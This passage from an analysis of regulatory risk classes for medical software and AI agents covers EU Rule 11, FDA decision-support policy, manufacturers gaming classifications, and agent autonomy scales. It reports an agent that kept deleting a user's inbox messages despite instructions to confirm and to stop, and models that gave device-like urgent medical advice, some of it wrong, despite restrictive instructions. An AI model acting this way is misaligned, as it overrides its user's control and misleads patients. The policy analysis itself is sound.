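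COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of this text. COCIR is the European trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy, health IT and electromedical companies, so its members would bear the cost of higher classifications. COCIR's main objection is that class I, the supposed default, would be empty. The first two items cover serious and critical situations, the third covers any software intended for a disease in a non-serious situation, and the strictest applicable provision always takes precedence.

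Taken literally, the text supports COCIR, but this reading has an odd consequence that COCIR doesn't spell out. Software that drives care in a critical situation would nearly always meet the description in the first item as well, since critical situations are those in which a patient may die or suffer lasting harm. It would then be in class III, and the clause that puts it in class IIb would almost never apply.

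The drafters presumably meant something else. If the first sentence of each item refers only to software that *treats or diagnoses*, the proposal follows the IMDRF grid almost cell by cell:

| What the output does | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | IIa | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | I | IIa | IIb |
| Treats or diagnoses | IIa | IIb | III |

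On this reading, two cells of the grid stay in class I. The result differs from how the grid is usually translated into device classes only in that software that informs care in a serious situation moves up to class IIa, although IMDRF puts it in the same lowest category as the two class I cells. The missing words still matter because notified bodies and courts apply the text as written, and the Hamburg judges were reluctant to read a safety rule narrowly.

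COCIR also objects that the distinction between informing and driving would now decide whether software stays in class I. It argues that the ambiguity was tolerable until now because both usually led to a notified body. This objection fits neither reading of the proposal. Read literally, the proposal puts nothing in class I. On the reading in the table, software that informs and software that drives are in the same class except in critical situations, where the choice is between IIa and IIb. The boundary of class I on that reading is between driving a decision and making a diagnosis. That boundary isn't much clearer, because IMDRF counts an "aid to making a definitive diagnosis" as driving, and a program that prints a probability of disease could pass for an aid or for the diagnosis itself.

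COCIR's criticism of the definitions is stronger. IMDRF's definition of informing mentions both listing options and gathering information but doesn't make clear whether software has to do both. Much software gives one conclusion and no options, so a strict assessor would conclude that nearly all of it drives decisions. Manufacturers could be tempted to simply write "informs" in the statement of intended purpose, as the next section discusses. COCIR also finds "risk of causing" unclear, because the risk could belong to the output, the disease, the situation or the whole chain of events that follows.

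COCIR would drop informing and driving altogether and ask whether a health professional oversees the output:

| Professional oversight | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | I | IIb | III |
| Yes | I | IIa | IIa |

An app that patients use to check their own moles for melanoma would be in class III, or in class IIa if a professional oversees it. Software that helps doctors detect a stroke on a scan would be in class IIa. Software for seasonal allergies would stay in class I whether or not a doctor is involved. COCIR argues that the change is practical because an assessor can find out whether a professional sees the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it, whereas the difference between informing and driving is largely a matter of wording.

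This argument has some merit, but COCIR defines oversight very broadly. Its definition includes a doctor who approves each drug dose before the patient receives it, but also one who approves nothing and monitors the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard that shows whether accuracy is slipping. The second doctor may not learn about wrong doses until a month after patients have received them. COCIR adds that oversight must be timely, effective and more than nominal, but its dashboard example is hard to reconcile with that condition. If both arrangements count, the manufacturer of a melanoma app for patients could move the app down two classes without anyone checking a patient's result before the patient relies on it. The section "Autonomy and action authority" covers how well even the first kind of oversight works.

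Classifying by oversight would also put a program that lists published treatments for stroke and a program that selects one of them in the same class, IIa, if a doctor oversees them. The Commission's version distinguishes between the two programs, and the second is much more likely to mislead the doctor. The oversight test probably benefits COCIR's members, because imaging and radiotherapy products mostly go to hospitals, where a professional is nearly always present.

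COCIR would prefer to have no class III for independent software. It found only three class III software products in the EU's device database. All three program implanted nerve stimulators and are in class III because of the implant. COCIR also argues that hardware used to diagnose melanoma or stroke would reach only class IIb, and that studies of existing patient data can be better evidence for diagnostic software than a new clinical investigation. The comparison with hardware is a fair challenge, but the count is weaker evidence, because manufacturers work hard to avoid class III, so few products would be in it even if more belonged there.

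COCIR calls the grid's terms outdated and wants the law to follow IMDRF's 2025 document instead. But IMDRF did not withdraw the grid, which the Commission has relied on, when it published that document.

Other groups are lobbying on the wider reform. The European doctors' association, CPME, published its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) in March, and the industry body MedTech Europe (2026) was still asking for changes in May. Until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current Rule 11 applies, and the Hamburg court's reading of "provide" is among the precedents.

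### The American exclusion for decision support

In the United States, the equivalent dispute is about whether software is a device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about patient care. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
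2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

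Software that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review before sale, however serious the disease. But Congress allowed the FDA to bring an excluded function back under device law if the agency finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA must first publish a proposed order and take comments.

The program that judges moles fails the first criterion because it analyses images. The arguments have been about the third and fourth criteria. In a 2019 draft of its guidance, the FDA used IMDRF's grid, including the distinction between informing and driving, to decide which products it would leave alone. In the final version of September 2022, it dropped the grid and interpreted the statute's words much more strictly.

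The FDA now held that software failed the third criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or a risk score for a particular disease. Software could pass if it gave a list of options, even a ranked one, but not if it gave a single answer. Software for time-critical decisions also failed, so a program that detected sepsis from a patient's records and raised an alarm was a device.

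The FDA's reason was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no advice appeared. The FDA considered both errors more likely when the software offers one answer instead of several, and worse when the doctor has no time to consider anything else. The psychology is plausible, and the IMDRF had reasoned similarly about urgent situations in 2014.

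It is less clear whether the statute allows it. The third criterion covers recommendations to a health professional and sets no limit on how urgent the decision may be. The fourth criterion addresses excessive reliance, and it would be largely redundant if the third already excluded every product that might encourage such reliance. Congress also provided a way to bring exempted functions back under regulation, which suggests that it expected some dangerous functions to meet all four criteria. Where guidelines supported only one treatment, the rule against single answers also let a developer escape regulation by adding alternatives that no competent doctor would choose.

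In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, filed a citizen petition asking the FDA to withdraw the guidance. The coalition argued that the agency had added limits that Congress had not enacted. The FDA rejected the petition but gave up part of the disputed position when it revised the guidance in January 2026.

Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. This is enforcement discretion, so the agency has not conceded that such software falls outside the law, and a later administration could reverse the policy without Congress. People will probably dispute what counts as "clinically appropriate", since the developer makes that judgement first and doctors often disagree about whether a second option is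 reasonable.

The FDA conceded less on urgency. Software for time-critical decisions can still fail the fourth criterion, because a doctor who has to act at once cannot study the basis of a recommendation. Automation bias is still part of the agency's reasoning there, and it fits that criterion better, because the criterion concerns whether the doctor can realistically check the software.

Even without any urgency, the fourth criterion is hard to apply to an agent like the one in deployment A, which summarises a patient's records for a clinician. The clinician can review the basis for the summary by opening the records, but reading them all is the work that the summary was supposed to save. The agent passes if "enabling" review means making it possible, but may well fail if it means that clinicians can be expected to do it on a normal working day.

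### Wording that invites disputes

Words like "provide", "inform", "drive" and "rely primarily" describe how much a product influences a person's decision. That influence is a matter of degree and depends partly on the person. A tired junior doctor may simply follow an output that a cautious specialist would treat as one opinion among several. An assessor who has only the manufacturer's documents cannot observe this influence, so each side can describe the same product to suit itself.

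The lawsuits and petitions arose where the choice of verb decided whether a notified body or the FDA would examine the product at all. IMDRF's grid has had the same ambiguities since 2014, but they have been fairly harmless because its categories impose no duties.

More concrete wording is easier to test. Anyone can check whether a questionnaire changes with the patient's answers, or whether the software gives one option or five. But developers can then redesign the product to fit the test. A fixed questionnaire may collect worse information than one that adapts, and a padded list of treatments is no safer than the single recommendation it replaces. The wording has to name a feature that an outsider can check and that is also relevant to the harm.

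Some agents have permissions that an assessor can test. In deployment B, the agent drafts bank transfers, and an assessor can inspect its permissions and try to move money without a human clicking to approve it. The assessor doesn't need to decide whether the agent "drives" the payment. Deployment A has no comparable permission to test, because the agent affects only what a clinician believes about a patient. For agents of that kind, a tier based on permissions would avoid the arguments about influence only because it wouldn't take influence into account.

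## How manufacturers influence the class of their own products

A manufacturer writes the statement of intended use that determines its product's class and pays to meet that class's requirements. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to think about the class while they write the label and design the product.

Gaming means changing a product's label, wording or design to obtain a lower class without lowering the risk. Suppose a program shows a probability of cancer next to each picture of a mole. If the manufacturer deletes "diagnosis" from the leaflet but leaves the probability on the screen, it is gaming the rules. If it removes the probability, it has changed the product, because the doctor no longer has a number to trust too much. If it keeps the probability because it sincerely believes that a number only informs, it has made an honest error, or perhaps no error, since the meaning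 of "inform" is so unclear.

Regulators accept that a manufacturer can change a product's class by actually redesigning it. When the FDA tightened its policy on clinical decision support in 2022, it said that some firms might revise their products to fit the non-device definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

Honest error is harder to separate from gaming, because both can leave a product in the same wrong class. OpenRegulatory thinks that neither of the skin-check apps in the Hamburg dispute was a medical device, and it considered two reasons why both companies had certified them anyway. They may have wanted contracts with health insurers, which often expect certified software whether or not the law requires it, or they may have misunderstood the rules. The consultancy thought the second was more likely. The first explanation still matters because it implies that some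 manufacturers want their software regulated as a medical device. Class I suits them because it gives their products that status without an outside audit.

### Describing the output as information

The Federation of American Hospitals' *FAH Comments on FDA CDS Draft Guidance* (2020) opposed the distinction between software that drives a decision and software that informs one. The federation argued that as long as a human makes the decision, the software only provides a recommendation, strong or weak. It wanted the FDA to drop the distinction, but a manufacturer could use the same argument to claim that almost any product only informs decisions. A doctor signs nearly every prescription, including those that a program has in effect chosen. The argument confuses who formally decides with what determines the outcome. If doctors accept a program's suggestion 99 times out of 100, its errors reach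 patients almost as often as they would without a doctor's review.

Under the EU's current rules, the word "informs" helps manufacturers most when their software is used in critical situations, where it can lower the class from III or IIb to IIa. It cannot lower the class to I, so a manufacturer that wants class I has to describe what its software does with a different verb.

The Johner Institute reads Rule 11 as covering diagnosis, treatment and monitoring, and argues that prediction and prevention are separate purposes. On that reading, software that calculates a patient's likelihood of developing a disease, or suggests exercise to avoid it, can be in class I. The institute's rule of thumb is that software belongs in class I if only patients use it and it does not monitor bodily processes, since diagnosis and treatment decisions are normally a doctor's job. It makes an exception for software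 that hands a doctor's task to patients, for instance by prescribing drugs and doses.

The Johner Institute offers this as the correct reading of the law, and the Regulation does list prediction and prognosis separately from diagnosis. But the rule of thumb gives manufacturers an odd incentive to remove doctors from a product's list of intended users, which might lower its class but would leave nobody qualified to catch its errors. IMDRF's framework instead treats unsupported use by lay people as a reason for a higher category. The institute itself concedes that gaps in Rule 11 could put software with a high potential for injury in class I.

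MDCG has tried to stop manufacturers from lowering their software's class by writing "monitors" instead of "diagnoses". Its revised guidance treats most monitoring software as providing information for diagnosis or treatment, so manufacturers gain little from the change in wording. The Johner Institute disagrees with MDCG's interpretation. The Hamburg ruling on "provide" similarly left companies little to gain by describing their software as merely passing information on.

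### Wellness claims and the WHOOP case

American law does not count software as a medical device if it is for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and has no relation to disease. WHOOP, which makes a wearable fitness tracker, relied on this exclusion for Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company told the FDA that the feature was not for diagnosing or treating anything.

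In a July 2025 warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA held that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says. It had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention those conditions. It also pointed to the product's design, which showed users a target range on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and to WHOOP's statement that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. The FDA found WHOOP's disclaimers ineffective, citing people who used the feature to monitor their hypertension.

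The agency also feared that a falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension. If a doctor then measured a high value, the doctor and patient might both attribute it to nerves about the appointment, and the patient could go untreated until a stroke or heart failure. WHOOP said it would continue to market the feature.

*Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had told Congress less than a month earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, a category that includes WHOOP's products. The following January, two of the same lawyers argued in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) that the FDA invented the "inherently associated" test. They have a point, because if a measurement has a medical purpose whatever its maker intends, intended use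 no longer determines whether the product is a medical device. But the FDA's account of the harm does not depend on that legal theory, because a wrong number can mislead a user however the product is labeled.

The FDA changed its policy on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *General Wellness* (2026) allows a product with non-invasive sensors to show blood pressure as a wellness feature. The product must not replace an authorised device or guide medical action, and the manufacturer must have validated any values that resemble those clinicians use. Neither the advertising nor the user interface may refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or claim that the product is "medical grade". The product may suggest seeing a professional when a reading falls outside a range suitable for wellness use, but it may not call the reading abnormal. One of the FDA's examples is a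 wrist-worn product that shows sleep, pulse and blood pressure, which is very close to what WHOOP sells.

The FDA closed the case on 17 June. In its letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency cited the new policy and changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, and said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version. It did not describe the changes, so an outsider cannot tell from the letter whether WHOOP made the feature safer or only reworded it. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. It also said the FDA had never questioned its accuracy.

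Of the FDA's new conditions, validation does the most to reduce the harm that the agency described in 2025, but it is a fairly weak safeguard because the manufacturer's own tests can be enough and nobody reviews them before sale. The restrictions on wording do much less, and one may even make the product less safe. The manufacturer can tell a user with a dangerously high reading that a check-up may be helpful, but not that the reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. To decide whether a wellness product is low risk, the FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, is an implant or uses technology that could be hazardous, such as lasers. It does not ask what happens if a user believes a wrong reading.

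A company can sell the same sensor and blood pressure estimate as a wellness feature or as a blood pressure monitor, depending on what it claims they do. Rewording the claims so that the product qualifies as a wellness feature now complies with FDA policy, even if the danger to a user with hypertension stays the same.

The earlier uncertainty also put companies that asked the FDA for advice at a disadvantage. Gonzalez and Newberger report that when smaller, more cautious firms asked about features like those on Apple, Garmin and Google watches, the agency told them their products were medical devices. The large companies had sold unregulated heart-rate monitors for years.

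### Sham options in decision support

The FDA's 2022 policy on decision support favoured software that listed several options over software that gave a single answer. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics often said that developers had to offer doctors an "artificial choice" even when clinical guidelines favoured one treatment.

Suppose a program recommends one antibiotic for a patient. Its developer could add two others that no competent doctor would prescribe and show all three as a ranked list. The doctor would ignore the last two and rely on the first as much as before. The program would have a lower regulatory burden but the same risk, or a slightly higher one if a hurried doctor chose one of the added drugs. Frier Levitt names no product that did this, so the criticism describes an incentive rather than a documented practice.

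Since January 2026 the FDA has tolerated single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate. This removes most of the reason for padding the output with extra options. When several options are appropriate, the developer still has to show them, as a good tool should anyway. But a developer whose program prefers one of two reasonable treatments can still declare the other inappropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined how to judge whether an option is clinically appropriate.

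Other features now matter more. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, presented pairs of products that differ in one respect:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates as a device | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours | Urgency |
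| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image itself | Input |

A criterion based on input is hard to game, because an outsider can test whether software reads an image. A developer that removes the image analysis has also made a real change to the product, though the change may not help if the image would have corrected an error.

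Developers can manipulate urgency more easily. A developer could market nearly the same risk score as either a next-day forecast or a forecast for the next few months, and emergency department doctors might use both versions in the same way. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said how long the forecast period has to be.

### Lenient authorities and transitional rules

A manufacturer can also benefit from where and when it brings a product to market, without changing the product or its label. This falls outside the definition of gaming given above, but it can still result in a lower class for an equally risky product.

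Government authorities supervise class I software in the EU. OpenRegulatory describes Hamburg as one of the German states where a company could still bring class I software to market, and thinks this was probably impossible in Berlin. It doesn't know whether Hamburg's authority lacked staff or expertise. This is one consultant's impression, and OpenRegulatory names no company that chose Hamburg for this reason. The Johner Institute offers some indirect support, having looked at Germany's directory of prescribable health apps and found that decisions by authorities and notified bodies did not always seem consistent.

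Transitional rules favor companies that launch early. In the Hamburg dispute, OnlineDoctor could use these rules but Dermanostic launched too late, which gave OnlineDoctor what DocCheck calls a head start. OnlineDoctor did nothing improper, since lawmakers had granted the delay. But for several years, two similar services faced different legal requirements because they launched at different times.

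### Disclaimers on general-purpose chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask the chatbot to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two Harvard-affiliated students, argues that this disclaimer is not enough. The FDA can infer intended use from a product's design, how it is distributed and what the manufacturer knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their health. The students argue that if it builds no guardrails against diagnosis, that is a design choice that shows OpenAI's intent.

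The first part of this argument matches how the FDA reasoned about WHOOP. The second part goes too far, because search engine companies also know that people look up their symptoms and do not stop them. ChatGPT Health differs from a search engine because OpenAI invites users to upload their records and the chatbot uses them to tailor its answers. That invitation seems to me better evidence of a medical purpose than the missing guardrails.

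A disclaimer might reduce the risk if it changed what users or the chatbot did. The October 2026 review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for health decisions, although their providers advise against clinical use. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a model within the FDA's non-device criteria.

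The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a decision support tool that the FDA had not authorised. The instructions were to support health professionals without directing them, and to avoid specific diagnoses or treatment orders, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked for preventive advice, for help with an emergency such as a stroke or sepsis, and finally for help on behalf of a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They repeated each request five times in each of five medical settings, so each percentage below is based on 25 answers. In a second round, they added to the instructions 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

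| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with either set of instructions | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern, short instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The instructions worked for routine questions and largely failed in emergencies, and the examples did not reliably help. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models behave. The FDA has also changed its policy, but it would probably still regard urgent advice of this kind as a device function. Weissman and colleagues also caution that they tested only two models, that the makers do not offer either one for this task, and that other instructions might have worked better.

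Device-like answers are not always dangerous. Some of the advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, is what a trained bystander should do, and a model that withheld it to stay out of the device category would be less safe. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That judgment seems too generous, because their list shows that Llama-3 recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either.

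The study did not examine any company's motives, but it is relevant to gaming because it shows that a developer cannot make a product a non-device simply by telling the model to behave like one. The FDA has not settled how to treat such products. Its August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI asked for views on how to assess their risk (FDA, 2026). In the EU, the maker's claims remain central. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, from 2024, says it is probably illegal there to offer, without the required approval, chatbots that are claimed to give patients medical advice. A general-purpose chatbot offered without such claims is harder to bring under these rules.

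### How common gaming is

The closest thing to a count is in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023). Clark and colleagues identified 119 devices with significant software components that the FDA had cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. They compared each device's public clearance summary with the manufacturer's marketing, looking for mentions of AI or machine learning.

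The marketing and the summary were consistent for 96 devices (81%). Another 15 (13%) were "discrepant", because their marketing used AI-related language while the summary did not mention AI and the device was not on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products. The marketing for the remaining 8 (7%) only hinted at AI with words like "smart". Of the 96 consistent devices, 52 were consistent because neither source mentioned AI. Without those, the discrepant share rises to 15 of 67, or about 22%.

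These figures do not measure gaming, because Clark and colleagues looked at claims about technology and did not check whether any device was in too low a class. They also did not establish the companies' reasons. A company that adds "AI" to a brochure may be exaggerating to customers without having hidden anything from the FDA. The threshold for AI-related language was also low, since the word "algorithm" on a web page could count.

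One of their examples, the ultrasound system NovaGuide 2, is more relevant to intended use. Its clearance summary describes measuring blood flow in the brain as an adjunct to standard practice, while its advertisement says that the system captures data "to identify brain illnesses and diseases". This difference in medical purpose can affect how a regulator treats the product, but the researchers did not count such differences.

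Statements of intended use are often too vague to check. *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*, a published debate, cites an analysis in which 132 of 139 EU statements for AI devices were incomplete. Many left out the setting or the patients. These omissions seem more likely to be careless than deliberate, unless assessors interpret them in the manufacturer's favor. A vague statement should normally lead to a higher risk class, because software for unspecified patients has to be classified as software for the sickest ones.

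This evidence can't establish how often manufacturers game the classification. A researcher would need to know each product's correct class, which is often what the parties dispute, and whether the manufacturer knew it. The most successful cases are also the hardest to find, because a product kept out of the device category doesn't appear among the FDA's clearances. Warning letters and lawsuits cover only the products that somebody chose to pursue. The Johner Institute also sees a growing tendency to put software in classes that are too high, so it is unclear whether the average product is classified too leniently.

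### Countermeasures

The FDA's main defence is to judge intent from a company's conduct as well as from the label. The rule it cited against WHOOP lets it consider the company's statements and the product's design and distribution, so a disclaimer is much less useful if the design contradicts it. In the EU, the legal definition of intended purpose relies more on the manufacturer's own documents, including its advertising. The Johner Institute wants classification to depend solely on purpose, not on what the software can do. That would make classification more predictable for manufacturers, but they would also gain more from careful drafting.

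Evidence from conduct arrives late, because the FDA can cite customers who monitor their hypertension with a wellness product only after people have started using it. The WHOOP case also shows how much the outcome depends on the agency's current policy, since the office that sent the warning closed the case eleven months later.

A second defence is the rule that the most demanding use determines the class, which stops a manufacturer from hiding a dangerous function among harmless ones. The FDA applies a version of this rule to wellness products, where a claim that implies medical use of any one function disqualifies the whole product from the wellness policy. The rule covers only the uses that the manufacturer admits to, unless a regulator can add those that the design and marketing imply.

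For a general-purpose chatbot, however, the combination would be drastic, because almost every dangerous medical use is possible. The American definition at least allows a narrower approach, since it includes or excludes each software function separately. The FDA's letter to WHOOP, for example, concerned only the tracker's blood pressure feature.

Competitors are the third defence, at least in Germany, where a company can sue a rival for selling a product in too low a class. They know the market, can read each other's advertising and have a financial reason to act when an authority does not. OnlineDoctor, for example, was bidding against Dermanostic for an insurer's contract. It had about 200,000 consultations to Dermanostic's 300,000, by the companies' figures. But a competitor has little reason to sue over a dangerous product that takes no customers from it. And if every company in a market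 uses the same favourable wording, none gains by asking a court to forbid it.

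## Autonomy and action authority

Action authority is an attractive basis for risk tiers because an assessor can test an agent's permissions. Autonomy is harder to grade. An assessor can check whether an agent has to wait for a person's approval, but people often approve actions without reading them.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates autonomy from action authority. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, but these organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

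IMDA calls authority "action-space", meaning the range of actions an agent can take with its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy, in IMDA's sense, is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. It depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. A software engineering agent can have any combination of the two:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
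|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists files but needs approval to read one; cannot write or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to find a fault; cannot write or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and releases it on its own |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between "agency" and autonomy. In its example, an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy but can do very little. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it can do more but decides less on its own.

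Hsu and colleagues compare two banking agents. One resembles deployment D, which looks things up unsupervised, and the other resembles deployment B, which drafts transfers for a person to release with one click. Judging by actions alone, they consider the read-only agent the lower risk. That seems right, but their scheme treats drafting something for a person as one of the mildest actions and moving money as one of the most serious. B's risk level therefore depends on whether the person's click counts as part of what the agent does.

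When a clerk approves an agent's payment with a click, one way to decide whether the agent has the authority to move money is to check whose credentials send the payment. If the click lets the agent's own account send it, the agent has that authority, and the click is a safeguard. If the clerk has to log in to a separate system and release the transfer there, the agent has only drafted it. In both cases, a wrong account number gets through if the clerk doesn't look, so a cautious assessor would treat both agents as moving money until there is evidence that the clerk checks the payments.

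IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in how bad a failure could be, and autonomy as a factor that makes failure more likely. This is a good reason to assess the two separately. For example, closer supervision of B can make a wrong transfer less likely but doesn't reduce the amount transferred if one occurs.

### Two scales of autonomy

IMDRF describes four degrees of autonomy for medical software in its 2025 document:

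- **Non-autonomous:** a user considers the output when deciding what to do.
- **Supervised:** the output affects later care without anyone approving it, but a user supervises and can intervene or stop the device.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect without a user in some cases only. For example, the software may clear normal findings itself and send abnormal ones to a clinician.
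- **Autonomous:** the output affects the next clinical action or decision without any user intervening.

IMDRF does not offer these as risk classes, and manufacturers may use other terms. It describes separately how far software can change itself. A program that only advises doctors may still retrain itself on new data without anyone's approval, so it would be autonomous in how it learns but not in how it is used.

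Feng and colleagues instead define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Their example is a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, tools and request the same at every level to show that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capabilities.

| User's role | What happens | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
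| Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Every action, by starting or approving it |
| Collaborator | The two share a plan; the agent summarises reports while the user analyses data | The plan and the agent's work, which the user can edit or take over |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to pursue | Feedback, requests for changes and a pause |
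| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs a password or a sign-off | Approval or rejection at those points |
| Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone | An activity log and an emergency off switch |

Roughly, an agent is non-autonomous in IMDRF's terms when its user is an operator, supervised when the user is a collaborator or consultant, conditionally autonomous when the user is an approver, and autonomous when the user is an observer. The match is poor in places, mainly because IMDRF grades what happens after the software has produced its output, while Feng and colleagues grade what happens while the agent is working.

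In their observer example, the agent produces a complete report without any help, which puts it at the highest of their five levels. If an economist then reads the report before advising anyone, the same agent is non-autonomous on IMDRF's scale. Deployment A, the agent that summarises patient records, can get the same two ratings. Nobody needs to direct which records it reads or what it leaves out, but a clinician considers the summary before acting. An assessor can learn from IMDRF's scale that the clinician has this role, and from the five-level scale that nobody watched the agent choose what to include, which the clinician may not know.

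IMDRF's description of supervision requires only a user who can intervene or stop the device. An observer who follows an agent's log and can shut the agent down seems to meet it, but if the observer has gone home, the agent is autonomous. The design is the same in both cases, so an assessor can't determine the degree of autonomy from the design alone.

The scales also differ in who counts as a user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that sends all its approval requests to a second agent would therefore be at the approver level, although no person approves anything. IMDRF counts patients, carers and health professionals as users, and suggests describing autonomy for clinical users specifically. This helps classify deployment C, where the patient may ask for the renewal but no doctor sees it before it takes effect.

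IMDA adapts the five roles into four levels of human involvement and treats the agent's instructions as a separate influence on autonomy. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has less freedom than one told to use its own judgment, even if nobody supervises either. C's agent works within set limits, so it has little freedom in this sense. But a risk tier depends more on whether a person can stop a particular action before it takes effect, and in C nobody can.

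### Twelve classes of action

For action authority, Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard the action is to undo and how much follows from it:

| Class | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reads or retrieves | Queries transactions |
| A2 | Analyses or computes | Scores or simulates |
| A3 | Drafts for a person | Writes an email or a memo |
| A4 | Recommends or routes | Suggests how to resolve a case |
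| A5 | Writes to internal records | Adds a case note |
| A6 | Submits or commits internally | Closes a case |
| A7 | Communicates externally | Notifies a customer |
| A8 | Makes a bounded transaction | Blocks a card |
| A9 | Moves funds | Releases a wire transfer |
| A10 | Files with a regulator | Reports suspicious activity |
| A11 | Changes access or infrastructure | Alters permissions |
| A12 | Delegates | Creates sub-agents or gives another agent credentials |

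Each deployment has a set of permitted actions and a set of prohibited ones. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests, draft code, and open or comment on a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The agent may not merge the change, release it, alter access controls, change how the software is built, or read secrets such as passwords.

Any permission outside the permitted set already breaks the bank's claim about its agent, but the prohibited set is useful for testing. Most of the prohibited actions are close to the agent's job, so testers know which actions to try to prompt. In another example, an agent reviews alerts about possible financial crime and recommends how to handle each one. It fails if it attempts to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, even if a technical control would have stopped it.

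The coding example also shows why the class number alone is a poor measure of danger. Reading is the lowest class, yet reading secrets is on the prohibited list. Hsu and colleagues leave data leaks out of the ordering and record data sensitivity separately. Without that record, the classification would not distinguish an agent that reads holiday policies from one that reads customers' bank details.

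IMDA describes authority more simply, by which systems an agent can reach, from a sealed test environment through the organisation's own systems to outside services, and whether it can change data there or only read it. This is less precise than twelve classes, but it works better for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Such an agent can do almost anything a person could do at the same machine, so a list of its tools would have one entry and give an assessor very little information.

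Both approaches need to start from what the agent can technically do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. IMDA advises organisations to block a tool through access controls instead of instructing the agent not to use it. By the same logic, if a bank's policy describes an agent as read-only but its credentials allow writing, the agent has the authority to write.

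### Whether a person's approval lowers risk

Suppose a reviewer stops a share *c* of the harmful actions an agent proposes. The remaining 1 − *c* still take effect, so anyone who puts an agent in a lower tier because a person approves its actions is assuming that *c* is fairly large.

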